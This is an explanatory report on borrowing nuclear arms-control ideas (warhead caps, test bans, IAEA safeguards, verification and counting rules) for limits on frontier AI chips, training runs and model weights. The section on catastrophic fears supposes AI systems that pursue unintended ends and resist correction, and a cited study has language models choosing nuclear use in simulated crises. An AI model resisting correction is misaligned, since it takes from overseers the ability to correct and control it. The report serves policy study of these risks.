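# Applying nuclear arms-control concepts to advanced AI: stockpiles, thresholds, verification and restraint

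## Nuclear arms control and frontier AI in outline

Nuclear arms control is how states, usually rivals, limit their nuclear weapons, or the testing, spread and use of those weapons, through agreements or reciprocal restraint. Over about sixty years, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, developed treaties, counting rules and inspection routines to do this. Researchers and officials who fear the consequences of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now draw on that experience. Their proposals include caps on computing chips, a ban on training AI systems above a certain size, and an international inspectorate.

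Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, resembles nuclear weapons in that it might do catastrophic harm and rival states are racing to develop it. But AI systems far too weak to cause a catastrophe already earn money and confer power, whereas a half-built bomb gives its owner some bargaining leverage at most. This difference affects almost every idea borrowed from nuclear arms control.

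### The aims of arms control

In *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, Jeffrey Larsen (2009) says that arms control includes any agreement by which states regulate part of their military capability or potential. During the Cold War, people came to expect arms control to involve a formal treaty, inspections and a means of enforcement. Larsen considers none of the three essential, because a state can act alone and cooperation can be tacit.

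Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, wrote the classic statement of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They wanted arms control to make war less likely, less destructive if it happened, and less costly to prepare for. Michael Krepon reprinted their definition in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). It begins with the claim that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition", because both sides want to avoid a war that neither would choose.

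That was a bolder claim in 1961 than it sounds now. Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, points out that even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things. Schelling and Halperin found the common interest in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. Their main example was the fear of surprise attack. If whoever fires first gains a large advantage, a state that would prefer peace but thinks war is coming has a reason to strike. Its opponent can work this out and prepare, which confirms the first state's fear. If both sides' weapons could survive a first strike, neither side would have this reason to hurry. On this logic, as Larsen notes, arms control may even mean agreeing to more of some weapon, whereas disarmament treats fewer arms as the goal.

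Jervis also identifies a weakness in the theory, which treats the two sides as interchangeable and mainly afraid. If one side is out for gain, there is less room for cooperation, though still some. He credits the great progress at the end of the Cold War mostly to changes inside the Soviet Union, and less to technical breakthroughs or intellectual ingenuity. This should caution anyone who hopes a clever enough design will bring reluctant governments to an AI treaty. Donald Brennan, another early theorist whom Krepon quotes, held that controls should remove more danger than they add, a test that suits AI as well as missiles.

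### Four tools

The simplest arms-control tool is a limit on numbers. The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 74 percent below the 6,000 that an earlier treaty had permitted, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. It also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The 800 limit kept either side from holding a large reserve of empty launchers that it could fill in a crisis.

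States can also limit testing, since a government has less reason to trust a new warhead it cannot test. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any yield. It has 188 signatories but has never entered into force. American officials allege that China set off a ten-ton explosion in June 2020, less than a thousandth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). China maintains that it honours its moratorium on testing. In October 2026 a senior American official, Christopher Yeaw, argued that the treaty's monitoring is not fit to verify a limit of zero. The dispute shows how hard it is to check for explosions just above that limit.

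Safeguards, the third tool, aim to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to new states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970 and with 191 parties, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and accounts for civilian nuclear material to detect its diversion to weapons. The IAEA reported more than 3,000 field checks in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. This work depends on access. On 2 February 2026, Iran told the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). The agency stopped all verification there after 28 February, the day the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, according to the Institute for Science and International Security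 (2026).

Finally, states can limit their arsenals without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced cuts to American nuclear forces and challenged Moscow to match them. Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later. Susan Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018) recounts that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the fastest large cut in its history. The pledges don't account for all of that reduction, since the period starts before Bush's announcement and the Soviet Union collapsed in the middle of it. Eli Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes the commitments as only politically binding and not verifiable, so no one could confirm that both sides kept them. The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), also finds that unilateral steps in general are quicker and more flexible than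 treaties but usually lack cooperative monitoring.

### Two kinds of nuclear verification

Verification is how one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement. *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda with James McKeon, mildly criticizes AI writers for switching between two forms of verification that have little in common.

In most of the countries the IAEA inspects, the government has promised to have no nuclear weapons, and the inspectors' job is to promptly detect any diversion of a significant quantity of civilian nuclear material. Verification between rival states differs because often both parties own nuclear weapons and intend to keep many of them. They agree on a limit or rule, and each checks whether the other complies. Inspectors may get extensive access to the other side's facilities, as they did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty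 of 1987, or the parties may rely on distant sensors, as with the test ban.

The difference matters for AI because safeguards do not limit the arsenals of the United States, Russia or China. An "IAEA for AI" might well check that a data centre in a third country is not training forbidden models, but it is a poor template for an agreement between the United States and China. Each already has frontier AI and would want to judge the other's compliance for itself. Panda and McKeon add that domestic and international politics have held back nuclear verification more than a lack of instruments has, and they expect the same with AI.

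### Nuclear treaties at the end of 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, leaving the two largest nuclear powers with no legally binding cap on the strategic weapons they deploy. Vladimir Putin had offered the previous September to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, but the United States never formally answered, according to Xiaodon Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Russia said in February that it would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. The United States wants a new treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and addresses China's build-up. China's disarmament ambassador replied that his country would not join such talks at this stage and that the United States and Russia should reduce their arsenals first.

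The NPT is still in force, but its members' five-yearly review ended on 22 May 2026 without a consensus document, the third failure in a row (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). A dispute over one sentence was a major cause. The United States insisted on wording that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it, according to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

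On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes a small opening: Xi Jinping left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will engage in arms control. Daryl Kimball, who heads the association, was unimpressed, and wrote in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations with either Russia or China. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that a model built for two superpowers can be adapted to three nuclear peers. The difficulty is greater for AI because the main rival to the United States in AI is China, which has never accepted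 a numerical limit on its nuclear forces.

### How companies make and run a frontier model

Developers train frontier models in data centres filled with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by American firms such as Nvidia and manufactured in Taiwan. Each model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers. Software feeds the network text in small pieces called tokens, has it predict the next token, measures the error, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the developers have a set of numbers that works well. These numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can copy it.

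Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into this process. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six. Take a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, about the size of a leading model of 2024:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A good chip of that period managed perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Training would have taken some 2,850 years on one chip, or about 65 days on 16,000. Newer frontier models take more computation. The 16,000-chip cluster draws as much electricity as a small town and is hard to hide. The finished weights, at two bytes each, come to 800 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

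Developers then train the model further, increasingly by setting it tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems, and reinforcing whatever succeeded. This later training can make the model much more capable, as can letting it work longer on each question once it is in use. Running the model earns revenue but also takes chips, often the same kind used to train it. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, after which nobody can withdraw them.

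The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese firms make the best models with published weights, which trail by some months. Unlike the bomb, which governments built, frontier AI comes from private companies, so a treaty between states would have to cover firms with their own customers and shareholders.

As of December 2026, frontier models work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. In July a group of technologists, quoted in Daryl Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), warned that "they could be close to automating AI research", a step that might take development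 beyond human understanding or control.

### Why people fear a catastrophe

One fear is that someone could misuse a capable model to help make a biological weapon or attack power grids and hospitals. Another is loss of control, in which a system might pursue ends its makers did not intend and resist correction. This worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. A third fear is that one state could gain a military lead. If a weaker state expected its rival's AI to become able to find its missile submarines or disable its command networks, it might feel pressure to act first, much as in the surprise-attack problem that Schelling and Halperin studied.

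Perry World House gives a reason to discount the last fear somewhat. AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy, and armies benefit from such technologies only as fast as they can work them into training, doctrine and routine, which takes years. The argument is persuasive for most military uses, but less so for cyberattacks, which need few soldiers. It gives little reason to worry less about misuse or loss of control, since either could happen without an army reorganising.

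These fears call for different limits. Someone worried about misuse will care most about who can obtain the model weights, while someone worried about losing control will want some control over training before it starts. A general afraid of falling behind cares about the gap between the two sides, and may accept a high limit if it applies equally to both.

### The steps in drafting a limit

Anyone drafting or judging a limit on frontier AI faces the problems in roughly the following order, and a mistake at one step tends to undermine the later ones.

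1. Choose what to limit: chips, training, finished models or particular uses. People disagree even about whether AI resembles a weapon.
2. Count what each side already has. A nuclear stockpile consists of weapons and weapon materials; for AI the nearest candidates are chips and stored models.
3. Set the threshold, the measurable level at which a duty or a ban begins, without knowing where the dangerous level lies.
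4. Work out what each side gives up by stopping there, given how useful AI is below the line.
5. Decide how each side will check on the other, by inspection, remote monitoring or some mixture.
6. Find terms that both can accept although one is ahead and each has secrets to protect.
7. Estimate the breakout time, which is how long a party would need to reach the forbidden level once it decided to cheat, and settle what the others would do about it.
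8. If no treaty is within reach, see what restraint can achieve without one, whether through matching pledges or something as modest as a channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents.

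## Choosing what to limit

A treaty has to name what it controls before anyone can count, cap or inspect it, and nuclear agreements have named quite different things. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, sort arms-control measures by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. The NPT applies early, to the technology behind the bomb. New START let both sides build weapons but limited how many they could hold. Other agreements restrict only how or where states use weapons they already have. Proposals for AI cover much the same range, so two people who both favour "AI arms control" may want to limit very different things.

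### Candidates for control

The most modest option is to ban a particular military use. According to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The nearest nuclear precedents are the treaties that keep nuclear weapons off the seabed and out of space, which ruled out certain deployments without shrinking anyone's arsenal. A ban like this does not restrict civilian AI, and negotiators can state it in a sentence. But it does nothing about a terrorist with a capable model, or about a system that its makers can no longer control. A rival also has little chance of checking whether a government is complying, because the software is inside a command bunker.

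Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating weapons that operate in the open by features outsiders can see. States worried about swarms of small AI-guided drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not AI guides them. Cold War negotiators similarly limited whole classes of missiles, because a rule covering only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. The drawback is that the ban also covers weapons nobody objected to.

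A limit on capability would come closer to what people fear, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Missile treaties offer a loose precedent, since the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty defined its banned missiles by range. But what a model does, unlike a missile's range, changes with what a user asks. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in inventory. Some dangerous abilities are also ones that society wants. They cite Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in operating systems and browsers by April 2026. Finding such flaws takes the same skill whether the aim is to exploit them or repair them. Developers also learn much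 of what a model can do only by testing it after training, when the weights already exist.

Limits on chips borrow from the control of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that every nuclear weapon needs. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), one of the works reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), proposes that participating states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that stay out. O'Keefe modelled it on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of nuclear technology for civilian use. That precedent is mixed because, as Dodge and Hochberg note, technology and trained people from Atoms for Peace sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. Hospitals, banks and search engines also use chips, so a tight cap would hold back a good deal of harmless work.

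A limit on training runs resembles the nuclear test ban, because a large run is a distinct event that takes place before anyone can use the resulting model. Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Lamberth and Scharre therefore consider training the most effective point to control access through computing power. They recommend that the United States, at a minimum, require companies to report large runs and to meet security standards for runs above a set size.

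The comparison with testing no longer holds once the training run ends. A state that has tested a warhead must still build its arsenal one weapon at a time, whereas a developer that has finished training has a working model it can copy. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA model in 2023, but someone leaked the weights on 4chan, an internet forum. Around that time, other developers were publishing open equivalents of leading models within 14 or 15 months. Lamberth and Scharre therefore want export controls and security rules for certain trained models too. Without some protection for the weights, a limit on training would not stop people from stealing and using models that have already been trained.

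States could also limit the speed of progress, as a nuclear freeze or testing moratorium does. This approach, called pacing, would slow gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. Drafters would not have to specify where danger begins, but they would need an agreed measure of progress.

### The objection that AI is not a weapon

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear framework almost entirely in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue first that AI has a broader range of uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the bomb dominates nuclear politics. They expect AI's most common uses to be commercial applications or military tasks, such as decision support, that involve no weapon. They also argue that AI's value rises continuously with performance, whereas a state either has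 the bomb or does not.

Horowitz and Kahn's other main objection concerns excludability, or how far anyone can keep others from obtaining a thing. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but in their view nothing in AI does. They would rather build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

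The argument from breadth is weaker than it seems. IAEA inspectors have always dealt mainly with material that is not a weapon, and the superpowers counted missiles and launchers partly because warheads were harder to see. Arms control can limit something other than a weapon, provided that someone can tell what the rules permit from what they forbid. Aviation standards bodies serve countries that mostly want their aircraft to land safely at one another's airports. Such bodies are less useful against a rival that expects to gain by breaking the rules.

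The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a sharper version of the objection. They argue that restraint is harder when outsiders struggle to distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) applies their work to AI, which has both features. An enrichment plant can also serve civilian or military purposes, but its product can be measured. Fuel for most power reactors contains up to about 5 percent of the fissile isotope uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent. No instrument can similarly show whether a data centre is training a customer-service model or a tool for cyberattacks.

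Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg argue that applying "count-and-cap" verification to AI is a category error. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument and that they edited it.) In their account, states compete over the inputs to AI: chips, chip factories, skilled people and electricity. They want the United States to deny these inputs to China and other rivals, and they reject negotiated ceilings.

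Dodge and Hochberg hold that computing time and the other inputs are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", but their own policy of denial requires officials to know where the chips go. Denial requires less than a treaty, because a supplier can refuse a sale without entering anyone's data centre. Still, a government that could track chips well enough to enforce an embargo would already have part of what it needed to verify a cap.

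In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) looks instead at who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The head of a frontier AI company has a somewhat similar power to release a model, but the harm comes later and indirectly, when other people misuse it. She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article (2026) by Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who find "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability in the nuclear world. A treaty that counted only what governments hold would not cover these releases. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. Their argument is persuasive for releases, which national law can regulate, but less so for a race between governments, because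 American law does not bind China.

Shaw and colleagues agree that AI is poorly suited to treaties that rely on states being able to define, limit and monitor what they cover. They propose "anticipatory arms control", or agreeing on restraint before a technology becomes militarised or hard to restrict. In April 2026 their research centre brought together more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and laboratories for a conference near Asilomar, California, where biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers later issued seven principles, including meaningful human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Principles can be ready sooner than a treaty, but inspectors can verify very little about whether they are being followed.

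### Chips compared with fissile material

Defenders of the nuclear comparison usually answer the excludability objection by pointing to chips. Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024), whose work Hatz summarises, argue that governments can control hardware in a way they can't control data and algorithms, because hardware is tangible and its supply chain is concentrated. Horowitz and Kahn themselves note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Lamberth and Scharre reported in 2023 that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment.

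Mauricio Baker reaches a similar view in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which draws on over fifty years of verification practice and more than a dozen agreements that required it. Baker concludes that verifying an AI treaty might become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have managed, if negotiators focus on things like chips and prepare the methods in advance.

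Sastry and colleagues concede that the analogy has limits. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Plutonium also stays inside the bomb, so an inspector can disarm the weapon by removing it. Chips are reused to train other models, and confiscating them does not affect the weights they have already helped produce.

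American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but they leak, which suggests that chips are only partly excludable in practice. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled the manufacturers Dell and Supermicro about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Dodge and Hochberg, who recount the case, also cite a Reuters review of more than fifty public tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. These services let a customer use a chip without importing it. The cases show the routes around the controls but not how many chips are involved, and smugglers and officials have both had time to adapt since.

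Chip controls can still have an effect when some chips are smuggled past them because, as Lamberth and Scharre argue, a frontier training run needs so many chips at once. The 2024-sized model discussed earlier took 65 days to train on 16,000 chips. With 1,000 smuggled chips of the same kind, training it would take almost three years. Better methods shorten that delay. The computation needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If language models improved at the same pace, the computation needed would halve four times in three years, and the 1,000 chips could then train the model in 65 days. The leading developers would have advanced further by then, so the controls would have preserved their lead without keeping the older capability out of reach.

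Chinese manufacturing threatens the controls more fundamentally. In 2025, Horowitz and Kahn expected that China could eventually reproduce the technology it lacked, not least because the controls made doing so profitable. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the controls at first affected only about 1 percent of a Chinese market that imported over $400 billion worth of chips a year. They expected that share to grow as chips that were then leading-edge became ordinary, which would give foreign suppliers more reason to remove American technology from their products.

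Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's chokepoints have a "half-life" of five to ten years. Over fifteen years, about as long as New START was in force, a five-year half-life would leave an eighth of the original leverage and a ten-year half-life about a third. These fractions give only a sense of scale, because nobody measures leverage precisely enough to calculate its decline.

So far, the chip controls seem to have slowed China without stopping it. Lamberth and Scharre wrote in 2023 that the controls, if successful, would effectively lock China out of the most advanced AI. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models trail the American leaders by some months. Smuggled, rented and domestically made chips may all have contributed, as may more efficient training methods and learning from American models' outputs, but no one has established how much each mattered. Limiting fissile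 material creates a much stronger barrier than limiting chips, because a developer with half the chips it needs can still produce a slower or weaker model, whereas a state can't build a bomb with half the necessary plutonium.

An embargo is imperfect evidence of how a treaty would work, though. China never agreed to the American controls and has strong reasons to evade them. If it had accepted a cap, its own officials would help enforce it, and smuggling from abroad might matter less. Chips made in China would be a greater concern, because they would not appear in any foreign supplier's sales records.

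### What scholars use the analogy for

It may not matter much that chips are a poor analogue for uranium. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history or theory to discuss AI governance. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their references for more. She included works that focused mainly on AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy but engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing law to particular AI applications.

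She sorted the works into four problem areas. The first is the early atomic age, when scientists and governments began trying to control a technology they barely understood. The second is international security, where works borrow strategic ideas such as deterrence. The third is international institutions and agreements, where an "IAEA for AI" is often proposed and often criticized. The newest is domestic safety rules, such as requiring developers to show that risks stay below a set level, as operators of nuclear plants must.

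Hatz's central finding is that many of these uses don't require AI and nuclear technology to be much alike. Nuclear theory supplies a vocabulary for strategic competition, and nuclear history supplies warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. It failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in the American lead. That history is relevant to any AI treaty offered to China, even if chips have little in common with uranium. Learning that a nuclear method would fail for AI is also useful.

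Gibbons also credits the analogy with making ambitious proposals respectable, since serious people once considered placing atomic energy under international control. But the analogy can also work against restraint. She notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI.

A literature review can show how scholars use the nuclear analogy, but not whether a borrowed policy would work. The Baruch Plan is a single case, no matter how many authors write about it, and no treaty limiting frontier AI exists to compare with it. The selection rules also excluded some critics who dismiss the analogy without working through a nuclear case, so the 43 works are not a representative sample of expert opinion. No one tested whether people who study nuclear history design better AI policy than people who study aviation or banking.

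### Desirability and feasibility

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) offer drafters a way to choose among the candidates, drawn from attempts at arms control since ancient times. They argue that arms control is most likely to succeed when its desirability and feasibility are both high. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and the danger of destabilising a crisis. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it and verify each other's compliance, and how many of them must take part.

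Applied to a narrow ban and a broad cap, the criteria give roughly these results:

| Criterion | No AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons | A cap on the general capability of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Small for most states | Very large, with commercial value on top |
| Perceived horribleness | High and easy to picture | Disputed |
| Clarity | Good, except for AI that only advises | Poor without a stand-in such as training compute |
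| Ability to comply | Good, since governments run their own launch procedures | Weaker, since private companies build the models |
| Ability to verify | Poor | Partial, through chips and data centres |
| States needed | The nine with nuclear weapons | The United States and China first, others as methods spread |

The launch ban comes out ahead, largely because it requires so little. It also depends less on strong verification than most limits would, since a leader who wants to keep the final decision has reason to do so whatever the other side does. However, a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want to automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with its Perimeter system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London result in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated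 crises, but it argues that a fixation on AI launching missiles draws attention away from more realistic threats. A ban can therefore satisfy every criterion on the list and still address only a minor part of the danger.

The cap has a serious clarity problem. Scharre and Lamberth observe that "no AI" is less clear than "no gas", and compare it to nineteenth-century states agreeing on "no industrialization". Even the 1899 ban on gas covered only gas delivered by projectile, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 without technically breaking it. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem by prohibiting weapons designed to blind, whatever their power or construction. But a ban based on purpose would suit a general-purpose AI model poorly, because its developer may have no single use in mind.

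A company could also cross a capability limit by accident, if it discovered only after training what its model could do. The mutual restraint on bombing cities between Britain and Germany collapsed after a similar accident in August 1940, when German bombers hit central London by mistake and Britain retaliated against Berlin.

In terms of desirability, a cap on AI capabilities is most comparable to limits on nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth explain that states largely gave up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, although nuclear weapons are more horrible, because nuclear weapons are much more valuable to them. This doesn't rule out a cap, since Washington and Moscow accepted limits on their most valuable weapons, under complicated rules. Scharre and Lamberth credit this partly to there being only two parties and to the limits applying in peacetime. They drew their criteria from the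 same cases the criteria explain, and did not weight them, so the criteria deserve some caution. The criteria suggest that a cap on frontier AI would be most likely to succeed while only two countries are at the frontier, and if it limited something both could observe, such as chips or large training runs.

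## Counting what exists: warheads, chips and model copies

Once negotiators have chosen what to limit, they have to find out how much of it each side already has. Nuclear negotiators counted the large objects they could watch, wrote rules for converting those objects into a number of warheads, and accepted that this left some weapons uncounted. Parties to an AI agreement could count chips fairly well but could hardly count stored models at all.

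### New START's counting rules

New START capped deployed warheads at 1,550, deployed missiles and bombers at 700, and launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800. What counted toward each cap depended on the treaty's definitions. A missile launcher was deployed if it held a missile and was not there for testing or training. A missile's warhead count was the number of re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere, actually mounted on it.

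The START treaty of 1991 used a cruder rule. As the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) explains, each side counted the other's launchers and multiplied by a number attributed to each type of missile, usually the most warheads anyone had tested on it. A missile tested with ten warheads but carrying four would normally have counted as ten under START, but as four under New START.

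The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, an arbitrary number, because neither side kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day and inspectors would have found none to count. According to Arms Control Association figures, a bomber can carry 16 to 20 weapons, so a force of 50 counted as 50 warheads but could have carried 800 to 1,000. An arbitrary rule that both sides accept is still better than no shared rule. The 2002 Moscow Treaty left each party to define a deployed warhead for itself, and the United States included bomber weapons stored at bomber bases while Russia excluded its own.

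Under New START the parties updated their totals every six months. According to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a State Department fact sheet, a shared database listed each missile by a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number, and each side had to notify the other whenever a missile went into or came out of a launcher. The treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles, but they had to stay at declared sites or spend no more than 30 days in transit between them. Any missile found elsewhere was a violation, so a single one was enough to show a breach, and neither side had to estimate how many missiles the other might be hiding.

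On 1 March 2023 the United States had 1,419 deployed warheads, 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to the Arms Control Association. The American government put its whole stockpile that September at 3,748 warheads, so the New START count covered well under half of it. The treaty did not track or limit warheads that had been taken off their missiles. Both sides could tolerate this because a stored warhead needs a launcher, and launchers are big, slow to build and visible from space.

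### Why nuclear accounts never balance

Plutonium and enriched uranium are harder to count than missiles, because plants handle them as powders and liquids. Inspectors compare the books with what they measure:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The difference between the nuclear material a plant has on record and the amount it measures should be zero but almost never is, because instruments have errors and some material sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent has an ordinary error of 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so the measurement could be off by ten bombs' worth of plutonium even if nobody is cheating.

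In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a fifty-year history of American plutonium. Its records listed 2.8 tonnes more than it could locate, out of about 111 tonnes made or acquired. The difference would be enough for 350 bombs at 8 kilograms each. The department blamed measurement error, spills, residues and bad record-keeping. A real theft could go undetected within a gap like this, although the gap doesn't show that anyone stole plutonium.

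Accounts also cover only the places a state declares. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that an earlier IAEA system, built around declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq nearly acquired a bomb while inspectors were visiting.

### How many AI chips there are

Chips should be easier to count than nuclear material, some of which gets stuck in pipes during processing. Chips come in whole units with serial numbers, so if the records show 10,000 and inspectors find 9,900, 100 are missing.

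Outsiders do not have the sales records, however. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company revenues, chip prices and press reports. It converts these sales into H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak arithmetic speed relative to the H100, the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running at that point, because chips take months to install.

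Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90 percent interval that spans about a factor of two. A range that wide around the total would run from 14 to 28 million chips, though errors for different chips should partly cancel. The estimates also omit chips from smaller designers and do not subtract retired chips. Epoch AI compares its Nvidia figures with Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 7 million chips of its two main families by October 2025, and the result is reassuring.

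The stock also grows quickly compared with the pace of diplomacy. About 13 million of the 20 million arrived in 2025, tripling the stock. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), find that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued in 2026, about 33 million more have arrived since, and the world now has over 50 million. A treaty would need a proper count rather than an extrapolation like this one.

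A cap on chips would also need a rule for adding up different types. In Epoch AI's data, a B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, equals about 2.5 H100s, and an H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, equals about 0.15. A cap of one million chips could allow about 2.5 million H100-equivalents if all were B200s, or about 150,000 if all were H20s. Even this conversion suits some uses better than others. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has more memory than the H100, which makes it much better at running models than at training them.

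Chips can be counted by owner, user or location. Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. By location, 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world total. In a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the gap between a tenth and an eighth is half a million, nearly as much as the two Memphis data centres of xAI, a leading American developer, held at the end of 2025. Some of the gap comes from differences in method, but China's total under a treaty would still depend on whether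 chips were counted by location or by user.

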